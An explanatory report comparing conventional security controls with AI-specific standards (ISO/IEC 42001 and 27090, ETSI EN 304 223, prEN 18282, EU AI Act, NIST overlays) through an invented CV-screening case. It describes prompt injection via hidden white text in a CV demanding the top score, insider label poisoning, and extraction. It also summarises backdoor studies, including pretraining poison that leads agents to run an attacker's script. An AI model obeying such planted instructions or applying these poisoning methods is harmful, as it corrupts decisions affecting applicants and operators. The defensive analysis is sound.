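# Security requirements for AI systems compared with conventional IT security controls

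## Conventional security controls and what an AI system adds to protect

Information security is the protection of information, and of the computer systems that hold it, against unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. Organisations protect both with controls, which are technical or organisational measures that lower a security risk, such as passwords, backups and staff training. Most organisations take their controls from lists that standards bodies wrote for ordinary IT systems. An AI system needs those controls too, since it runs on servers, networks and user accounts like any other software. But it also contains a model, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, and attackers can reach that model in ways the standards bodies did not have in mind when they wrote the lists.

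### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm to information into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004) defines these terms for US federal agencies. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is the disruption of timely and reliable access to it.

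The ISO-based definitions reproduced by NQA, a certification body, equate integrity with the accuracy and completeness of information. This differs from defining integrity as the absence of unauthorised modification, and the difference matters for AI. If an authorised clerk enters false records in a file, the file is inaccurate even though no one has modified it without authorisation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the other widely used body of guidance. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines security controls as the safeguards or countermeasures that protect these three properties and manage security risk. A glossary from the Cyber Policy Portal, following ISO, defines controls more broadly as any administrative, managerial, technical or legal method of modifying risk, which includes contract clauses as well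 as firewalls.

Access rights, logging and patching are three common conventional controls. Access rights determine who may read, change or run what, and the principle of least privilege limits each account to the rights its work requires. Logging records who did what and when. It prevents little by itself, but it lets staff notice an intrusion and reconstruct it afterwards. Patching replaces software that has a known flaw with a corrected version, so that attackers cannot use the flaw to bypass access rights. Setting access rights depends on a decision about who may do what, logging depends on a reader who can tell a suspicious entry from a normal one, and patching depends on somebody being able to locate and correct the flaw.

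### How an organisation chooses its controls

ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements for an information security management system, which consists of the policies, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to choose and maintain its controls. According to the consultancy GRC Solutions, the organisation first assesses its risks, then selects controls to address them, and then compares its selection with Annex A, the standard's own list of controls, to check for omissions.

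The outcome goes into the Statement of Applicability. According to SecAware's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022), which is based on the 2013 edition of the standard, the statement must contain the necessary controls, the reason for including them, whether the organisation has implemented them, and the reason for leaving out any control in Annex A. The certification body DQS reports that the 2022 edition kept this requirement unchanged. For example, a firm that writes no software might leave out the controls on secure coding, but it would have to record why.

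NIST's method bases security controls on the damage a failure would do. For each type of information on a system, the organisation rates the effect of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rating is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one, which includes loss of life. Radack gives the example of a purchasing system whose contract information rates moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, and whose routine administrative information rates low on all three. The system takes the higher rating for each property, which gives moderate, moderate and low. The highest of those three ratings sets the impact level of the whole system, here moderate. The organisation therefore starts from the moderate baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems at that level. It then tailors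 the baseline by removing controls that do not apply, adding others and filling in values such as how often to scan for flaws. It must account for every control in the baseline and record its reason for each removal.

An organisation uses the ISO list to check controls it has already selected, whereas one following NIST starts with a baseline and then tailors it. The ISO list is not divided into levels. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* counts 93 controls in the 2022 edition, 11 of them new, down from 114 in the 2013 edition. NIST baselines have more controls when the stakes are higher. Secureframe, a vendor of compliance software, counts 370 controls and enhancements at the high level, 287 at moderate and 149 at low. Neither the ISO list nor the NIST baselines are complete. SecAware points out that the 2013 standard contradicts itself by presenting Annex A as both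 comprehensive and not exhaustive, and DQS takes the notes in the standard to mean that organisations may add controls from elsewhere. NIST states that its baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, meaning capable attackers who stay in a network for a long time. An organisation can therefore follow either method correctly and still lack a control that a new kind of system needs.

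### The recruitment case

The example here is an invented employer, adapted from a use case in NIST (2026), a draft outline of additional controls for predictive AI. In the NIST use case, a model scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place.

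The invented employer holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate instead. It buys a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text) from an outside developer and fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task) on 40,000 past applications. The model screens 2,000 CVs a week, and the employer retrains it every month on hiring outcomes. About 8,700 CVs arrive between retrainings, nearly all from strangers, and the employer bought the system so that its staff would not have to read them all.

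The language model departs from NIST's predictive example but is still plausible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, notes that generative models also do predictive work. Because a language model follows written instructions, it exposes the employer to an attack that a plain scoring formula would not.

### The parts that need protection

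ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and operators of AI systems to keep an inventory of their assets. The table below shows the AI-specific entries that the employer's inventory would contain. Both the employer and the details in the last column are invented.

| Part | What it is | In the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|
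| Training data | The examples from which a model learns | 40,000 past applications, then each month's hiring outcomes |
| Training pipeline | The programs and accounts that gather the data, run the training and install the result | The monthly retraining job |
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour | The bought model's numbers after fine-tuning |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer or operator supplies along with each input | The criteria for scoring a CV |
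| Retrieved documents | Texts that the system looks up and adds to the input | Job descriptions and the hiring policy |
| Tools | Functions through which the system acts on other software | Entering a score, sending an invitation |
| Logs | Records of inputs, outputs and actions | CVs received, scores given, messages sent |

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools instead of only producing text or scores. The employer's system becomes an agent once it can send invitations by itself.

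Most of these parts are files or programs, and access rights protect them as they would protect a payroll, but changes and leaks have different effects. A change to the weights is harder to spot than a wrong figure in a salary table, because nobody can tell from reading them that the model now favours the wrong candidates. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and that an ordinary record of a system's configuration may omit machine learning libraries and model architectures. Vassilev and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to memorise some of their training data, so an attacker who can only query the model may still learn about past applicants, even if the application database stays locked. The logs can also expose applicants, because they hold the personal details of everyone who applies.

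### The main attacks

Poisoning means planting data or altered model components so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that returns the attacker's chosen label whenever the picture contains a square of white pixels. In a CV, the trigger could be an unusual phrase.

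In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input that makes it give a wrong result. In one well-known case, vision systems classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model acts against its operator's intent. It exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to the operator's prompt before the model processes them. The instructions may come directly from the user or from a web page or document that the system consults.

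Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or recovering its parameters, by querying it. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights file. Breaking into the server and copying that file is conventional theft, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

The conventional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability still cover most of these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy, and their "privacy" includes what security specialists call the confidentiality of a model. Evasion damages integrity and extraction damages privacy, while poisoning can either steer a model's answers or make it useless to everyone. Prompt injection can damage any of the three. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth category, misuse, for attacks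 that get round the owner's restrictions on a model's outputs.

### Harm through permitted acts

The biggest change with AI is how harm reaches the system. Conventional controls mostly separate authorised from unauthorised acts, and NIST describes the task of a security programme as protection against "unauthorized system activity or behavior". But an AI system can be harmed through data it was allowed to receive or queries a user was allowed to make.

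Suppose an applicant hides a sentence in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the employer's model to award the top score. The web form accepts documents from anyone, so access controls don't block the upload. The log records a valid upload followed by a score. The software is fully patched. All three controls have worked as they should, but the hidden instruction may still get the applicant an interview.

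Insiders with valid access can do the same. A hiring manager who is allowed to record outcomes repeatedly marks weak recruits from a favoured agency as successes, and each retraining teaches the model to prefer that agency's candidates. A recruiter with a valid account submits thousands of made-up CVs, notes the scores and uses both to train a copy of the model. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "black-box" when the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system's inner workings. They consider these attacks the most practical because they use interfaces "readily available for normal use".

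The employer could make all of this unauthorised by forbidding it in its terms of use. ISO's vocabulary, as reproduced in O'Reilly's *Terms and Definitions*, defines an attack as any attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it or make unauthorised use of it, and a poisoned training set probably falls under that. A prohibition would help in a later dispute, but dishonest CVs would still arrive through the same web form and in the same format as honest ones. ISO's notion of integrity as accuracy describes the harm better, since false hiring outcomes are inaccurate whoever enters them, but a list of access rights does not show whether a statement is true.

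Conventional security already deals with a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary website form field, and programmers have long screened input for them. NIST proposes screening the data that enters a model for system commands in much the same way. This is feasible where commands have a fixed form, but an instruction to a language model can be any sentence, so one planted in a CV can resemble the applicant's ordinary self-promotion. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the mathematical security proofs that cryptography often relies on, so developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

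Conventional controls remain necessary because an intruder with an administrator's password can alter the training data or copy the weights without using any of these subtler methods. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the project drafting the additional controls, describes the security of AI systems as closely intertwined with that of the infrastructure they run on. Much of the drafting so far extends familiar controls to new objects. Least privilege, for instance, covers models and training pipelines as well as people, and NIST suggests giving each pipeline its own identity and access only to the data sets it needs. BSI, the British standards body, advises organisations that already use ISO/IEC 27001 that model evasion and bias may call for controls beyond it. BSI has a commercial interest in that advice, but the recruitment case supports it. The employer's Statement of Applicability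 can list all 93 controls as implemented and still have no entry for a hidden instruction in a CV, unless the employer's own risk assessment identified that risk.

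## What the ISO, European and NIST documents require

An employer that wants to close the gap in its Statement of Applicability can use six documents from standards bodies, two of them unfinished. The table lists them with the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places its heaviest technical requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including recruitment software. The Act is the only entry that binds private organisations directly, because standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory.

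| Document | Kind | Whom it binds | Certification | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements for an information security management system | Organisations that choose it or accept it by contract | Yes, of the organisation | 2022 edition in use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Organisations that choose it or accept it by contract | Yes, of the organisation | In use since December 2023 |
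| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Nobody | No, since it only gives advice | New in October 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Organisations that choose it or accept it by contract | ETSI has a separate document on assessing conformance | European standard since December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Security specifications for high-risk AI systems | Nobody yet | None yet | Draft, with publication forecast for January 2027 |
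| NIST AI overlays | Additions and adjustments to NIST's conventional controls | Nobody; organisations apply them as needed | No | One outline from January 2026, no full draft |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Conformity assessment under the Act | Applies to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027 |

Anyone can download the ETSI and NIST texts, but ISO sells its standards. DIN, the German standards body, sells even the draft of prEN 18282, from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

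### Two standards for running an organisation

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages risk but leaves it to identify its own risks, so the standard requires action against an attack on AI only if the risk assessment identifies that attack. For example, once an employer has recorded "an applicant manipulates the model" as a risk, it has to choose a treatment, justify it and later check whether it worked.

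ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same design to AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the AI Act and NIST's voluntary AI risk framework. The two ISO standards share a clause structure and a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, so a firm that already runs one system can extend it to the other. The main novelty is that ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment where an AI system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. For the employer, that would mean assessing how a wrong score affects the applicant as well as the company.

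ISO/IEC 42001 widens the range of harms that an organisation considers but adds rather little to its technical defences. Its Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. The headings in the public contents list cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of the system, data, information for interested parties, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. None is about security, so a firm worried about theft of its model weights has no obvious heading to look under, whereas every control in the annex to ISO/IEC 27001 concerns information security in some way. Some controls on data or the life cycle may still help against an attacker, for instance by making the organisation record where its data came from. Dhiman's examples of the risk sources in another annex are model drift, which is a model's gradual loss of accuracy as circumstances change,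 and lack of explainability, neither of which needs an attacker.

### What a certificate shows about a model

Accredited certification bodies audit organisations against both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Dhiman stresses that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes, not the placing of a specific system on the market. The same is true of ISO/IEC 27001.

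The employer's auditor reads the risk assessment, compares the Statement of Applicability with what staff actually do, and asks for evidence that managers review the results. A pass supports the claim that the employer has a working procedure for finding and treating security risks, but not that the CV model resists hidden instructions, because the audit does not require anyone to attack the model. The employer also retrains the model every month, so it replaces the weights twelve times a year. The auditor can check how the employer approves each retraining, which is useful, but the certificate is not based on a test of the weights in use on a given day.

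An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers only the part of the organisation described in its scope statement. The outside developer that sold the language model may hold a certificate that covers its cloud service but not the team that trains its models. An employer that relies on the certificate should ask for the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability, and should ask separately for test results on the model.

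A certificate still has some bearing on the model's security. If the employer's risk assessment includes the hidden instruction, an auditor can ask which control addresses it and whether that control works, and can ask again a year later. A firm with no management system might commission an excellent test of its model once and never repeat it. How much a buyer can infer from a certificate depends mostly on whether the risk assessment covers AI attacks, which the certificate does not show.

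### ISO/IEC 27090 as a source of risks

The newest ISO document, ISO/IEC 27090, can help an organisation with that assessment. It provides information on the consequences of threats specific to AI systems, and on how to detect and mitigate them, for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), reproduces this official scope and gives the publication date as 14 October 2026.

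ISO27001security, a website independent of ISO, describes the standard's contents in its review *ISO/IEC 27090*. One main clause covers applying information security, the next covers types of compromise, and a third covers mitigations, including how they interact with threats and with each other. The annexes map attacks to assets and life cycle stages, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each that describes the threat, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it.

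The list includes poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. It also includes membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and model inversion, where an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs. The employer could check whether each threat applies to CV screening and record the answers in its ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment. Prompt injection would then have an entry, and the employer would have to decide what to do about it. The standard's one page per threat is probably enough to recognise a risk but too little to build a defence from, though it has a long list of references to research and practical advice.

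ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by motivated and capable adversaries while largely disregarding insiders and accidents, such as design flaws, bugs and power problems. Both omissions matter in the recruitment case. A hiring manager who marks weak recruits as successes damages the next model equally whether the manager wants to favour an agency or has misread the form. An employer that based its risk assessment only on a list of attacks by outsiders could miss both cases. ISO/IEC 27001 does not limit the assessment to outsiders or to malice, so the employer can add these risks itself, but the new standard offers little help in identifying them.

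### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI EN 304 223 deals more directly with the AI system itself. It developed from a UK government code of practice and joint guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards organisations voted to approve it, as IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports, and ETSI lists its adoption date as 8 December 2025. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard.

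The text has 13 principles in five phases:

- Secure design has four principles: staff awareness, design for security, threat and risk assessment, and human responsibility.
- Secure development has five: protecting assets, infrastructure and the supply chain, documentation, and testing.
- Secure deployment has one, on communication with users and others affected.
- Secure maintenance has two: updates and monitoring.
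- Secure end of life has one, on disposing of data and models.

ETSI assigns these duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator deploys or maintains it, and a data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data. One organisation can hold several roles. The employer holds all three, because it fine-tuned the model it bought, runs it, and decides which applications and hiring outcomes go into the next training round. It is less clear where the applicants fit. ETSI defines "affected entities" as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems, which looks like a drafting slip because it leaves out the people whom a model rejects.

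ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation that claims to meet the standard must therefore satisfy the requirements but may depart from the recommendations. Of the standard's 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should".

ETSI's provisions are split unevenly between requirements and recommendations. All six provisions on the supply chain and both on disposal are requirements, but only one of the five on human responsibility, two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring are. Operators have to keep logs, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse them for unexpected behaviour, so an organisation could meet the monitoring requirement without noticing that its model had changed. The requirements mostly cover things an assessor can find in a file, such as inventories, documentation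 and risk assessments. The standard relies more on recommendations where somebody has to judge whether a model is behaving properly, which may reflect how immature the techniques are.

Some of the requirements are also hard to check. Developers and operators must ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but ETSI does not specify how strong an attack the systems must withstand or how often attacks may succeed. For evaluation, it refers to TS 104 216, a companion document that techUK described as still in development in January 2026. ETSI also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls.

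### Article 15 of the AI Act and the draft standard behind it

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its fifth paragraph, these systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, the solutions must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article does not specify how effective these measures must be.

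The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to prove that it breaks the law. An ISO certificate has no such effect. Dhiman treats neither voluntary certification nor legal conformity as a substitute for the other.

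The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that received the Commission's request. Under the draft, a provider describes the system's assets and circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The chapter on measures covers the Act's five problems in turn, with headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each one. "Control" here means only containing an attack's consequences over time.

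Each of the five problems gets roughly two pages. Threats to generative models, such as the employer's language model, get about one page at the end of the chapter, without the five headings. CEN and CENELEC define prompt injection through documents and other data, and a CV with a hidden sentence fits that definition. But they give it little space for an attack that any applicant can attempt.

The draft European standard prEN 18282 does not cover conventional security. CEN and CENELEC state that conventional security still applies to the infrastructure under an AI system, and they expect other standards and established practice to cover it. An informative annex recommends an AI management system and the inclusion of AI in the information security management system, but these recommendations are not binding. A provider that follows prEN 18282 could therefore still need other evidence that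 it has secured its servers.

Two of the draft's guiding principles are that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, and that a provider may use an alternative to a technique that is not reasonably attainable if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. There is a good case for this flexibility, since defences that work for an image classifier may not exist for a language model. But it also means that the strictness of the standard will depend on which justifications the authorities accept. The scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, which would leave less room for weak justifications if the criteria are precise.

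Article 15(5) focuses on third parties. An applicant who plants an instruction is plainly a third party, but it is doubtful that the article covers the hiring manager who records false outcomes, because the manager works for the employer and had permission to record outcomes. A measure that detects poisoned data should still help, whoever supplied the data.

The enquiry on the draft, in which national bodies vote and comment, began on 7 May 2026, and DIN took comments in Germany until 15 July. In September Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed prEN 18282 as under development. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, slightly later than the fourth-quarter 2026 target that CEN and CENELEC had set for the AI Act standards. To meet that target, the two bodies adopted exceptional rules in October 2025. Under these rules, they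 can skip the formal vote if the enquiry ends positively, in which case they deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. An objection that an expert raised in June 2026 may therefore not change the first edition.

No harmonised standard yet covers the Act's security requirements. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission has listed the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which concerns quality management under Article 17.

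The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Its recitals, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the delayed preparation of standards as one reason. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. These dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027 as forecast, providers of recruitment systems will have less than eleven months to work with it before the rules apply, and the presumption of conformity will begin only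 once the Commission lists the standard.

The employer probably counts as a provider, because it built its screening system from a bought model and put that system into service itself. The rules may still not apply to it for a while. Legal 500 explains that a system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Monthly retraining on new hiring outcomes may not count as a significant change, but replacing the bought model with a newer one is more likely to.

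### NIST's overlay method

NIST starts with conventional controls and adapts them for AI, which is the opposite of CEN and CENELEC's approach. NIST describes an overlay as a way to customise existing controls for a particular technology or type of system. US federal agencies must implement NIST's baselines, but any organisation may apply as much of the AI overlays as it needs.

The January 2026 outline shows how NIST builds an overlay. NIST assumes that the organisation already runs a security programme, that the AI system is rated moderate and that the moderate baseline is in place. It maps the attacks in its own taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, its general catalogue, and identifies which of those controls the moderate baseline already includes. It then tailors each control, mainly by changing the wording of the requirement, filling in a parameter (a value that the control leaves to the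 organisation) or revising the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies the control.

The conventional control for vulnerability scanning requires an organisation to scan its systems for known flaws and lets it choose how often. For AI systems, NIST specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation derives from its risk assessment. In its revised discussion of the control, NIST also asks organisations to adapt their scanning to machine learning libraries and model files. An employer that retrains its model every month would have to decide whether each retraining is a significant change, and it would still choose the regular interval itself.

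The outline works through 11 example controls in this way.

| Control | In the moderate baseline | What NIST changes | Main point of the new discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | Discussion | Limit the rights of models and pipelines as well as people |
| Baseline configuration | Yes | Discussion | Record AI software, data pipelines and model settings |
| Impact analyses | Yes | Discussion | Examine how a change affects the model's behaviour |
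| Vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Parameter and discussion | Adapt scanning to AI components |
| Threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | No | Discussion | Track weaknesses in models, data sets and tools |
| Quality metrics | No | Discussion | Set standards that a model must meet before deployment |
| Reuse of threat and vulnerability information | No | Discussion | Apply lessons from earlier AI deployments |
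| Denial-of-service detection and monitoring | No | Discussion | Watch for uncontrolled queries and runaway retraining |
| Prevention of exfiltration | No | Discussion | Stop leaks of model details and training data through use |
| Detection of unauthorised commands | No | Discussion | Check incoming data for system commands |
| Automated real-time monitoring | Yes | Discussion | Look for signs of poisoning, evasion and extraction |

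Five of the 11 controls in the outline are already in the moderate baseline. The other six are new to an organisation at that level, but they also come from the existing catalogue, so the outline contains no control that NIST wrote for AI. NIST leaves the wording of all 11 unchanged, sets a parameter for one, and revises the discussion of each.

Reusing existing controls lets organisations keep the tools and assessment routines they know, and much of the catalogue is general enough to apply to AI systems. For example, preventing exfiltration used to mean stopping data from leaving the network. In the new discussion, it also includes stopping a deployed model from revealing its training data during ordinary use, a kind of permitted act that conventional controls tend to miss. However, the discussion helps organisations interpret a control without adding to its requirements, so a firm could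 secure its network boundary, leave the model's answers unexamined and argue that it had met the requirement.

The 11 controls are only examples. NIST lists 48 further candidates, including input validation, output filtering, provenance and automatic voltage control. It has asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and it intends to reconsider the assumption about the moderate baseline. That assumption matters to organisations outside the NIST system because the overlay can include an enhancement (a strengthened version of a control) without the basic control, which NIST assumes is already in place. Before adopting the six additions, the employer, which follows ISO/IEC 27001, would have to check that its own controls match the ones NIST assumes.

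NIST planned to publish full drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by 30 June, the end of the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. In early December the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still offered only the January outline. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The renaming did not change the planned use cases or NIST's earlier publications.

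The full series, due in 2027 if resources allow, will have separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents. The employer's system makes predictions with a generative model and may also act as an agent, so the employer would need at least three of the four. Only the predictive volume has reached the outline stage.

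## Protecting training data and the training process

The employer retrains its CV model every month on new data, so the model's security depends on where that data came from and who handled it. An attacker can act at any step in this process. An application enters through the web form, and a recruiter later adds a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give for that application, such as "did well at interview". The employer stores both, and a scheduled job trains the model on them. The new model then influences who gets an interview, and so which outcomes the employer can record next.

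| Point | What an attacker can do | Access control | Change control | Hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submit an application written to mislead the model | Little effect, since anyone may apply | No effect, since a new application changes no existing record | No effect, since the poison is there before the hash |
| Labelling | Record a weak candidate as a success | Keeps out people with no right to record outcomes | Shows who entered or altered an outcome | Reveals later alterations only |
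| Storage | Alter stored applications or outcomes | Blocks outsiders and most staff | Requires approval and leaves a trace | Reveals the alteration |
| Training pipeline | Alter the training program, its settings or the finished model | Limits the job to a few accounts | Makes a second person review the change | Reveals an altered file |
| Feedback for retraining | Supply misleading outcomes month after month | Little effect on people who may record outcomes | Treats each month's data as routine | Reveals later alterations only |

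In change control, one person proposes a change, another approves it and the organisation records both steps. ETSI requires processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure AI assets, which mostly extends change control and access rights to data sets and models. These controls work well for stored data and the pipeline, but much less well at the data's source and during labelling, where attackers can succeed using only actions they are permitted to take.

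### What a matching hash shows

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different code. If the employer computes a hash when a CV arrives and again before training, matching codes show that the CV did not change in between. The check does not detect problems that were already present when the first hash was computed, so a CV that arrived with a planted phrase will pass every month, as will a false hiring outcome that a manager entered before the first hash.

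*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image data sets that are published as lists of web addresses, from which users download the pictures themselves. Some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy one and serve different pictures to later users. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large data sets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Hashes stop this attack if the maintainer computes them when first indexing the pictures and users check their downloads against them. The maintainers of six of the ten data sets adopted this defense.

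Rejecting every image whose hash has changed can discard a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing a picture changes its hash just as poisoning does, so a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images, most of them probably harmless.

Hashing does not prevent the other attack that Carlini and colleagues described. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles and copied them in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a malicious edit shortly before a given page was copied. Editors might soon revert the edit, but the snapshot would keep it, and a hash of the snapshot would match for every later user. From past editing records, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, leaving aside obstacles such as rate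 limits and bans. They proposed, among other remedies, waiting before finalising the snapshot, because editors revert about 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models looked fairly safe, because even 0.1% of an enormous data set is more text than most attackers could plant. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce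 gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

In fine-tuning, the kind of training the employer does, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the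 attack to succeed on more than 90% of prompts that contained the trigger.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder attack. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns language, and then used clean data to train the model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned text looked like ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software fix, but it linked a type of file path to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

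Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. When a request contained such a path, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, with a rate of 10.5% in the largest model.

That 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and used the rare string, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and a complex behaviour probably takes more poisoned documents than gibberish does. Model buyers are still at risk, because a backdoor from the developer's pretraining data can survive later clean training, and the buyer's own data controls will not reveal it.

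Two other studies found limits on what poisoned data can do. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text favouring one company over a rival, again at 0.1% of the training text. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, this raised the preference for that company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, taught models a hidden liking for a person, religion or country, and found that the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000.

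One explanation is that teaching a model a fixed response to a fixed trigger takes a certain number of examples, while teaching it a general leaning takes a certain share of the data. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments used different models and different kinds of data. If it is right, the employer faces both cases. A secret phrase that earns a high score resembles the trigger attacks and might take only a few dozen examples. A hiring manager who favours one agency's candidates is teaching a general leaning, which would take a larger share of the outcomes.

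### Preventing poison from entering

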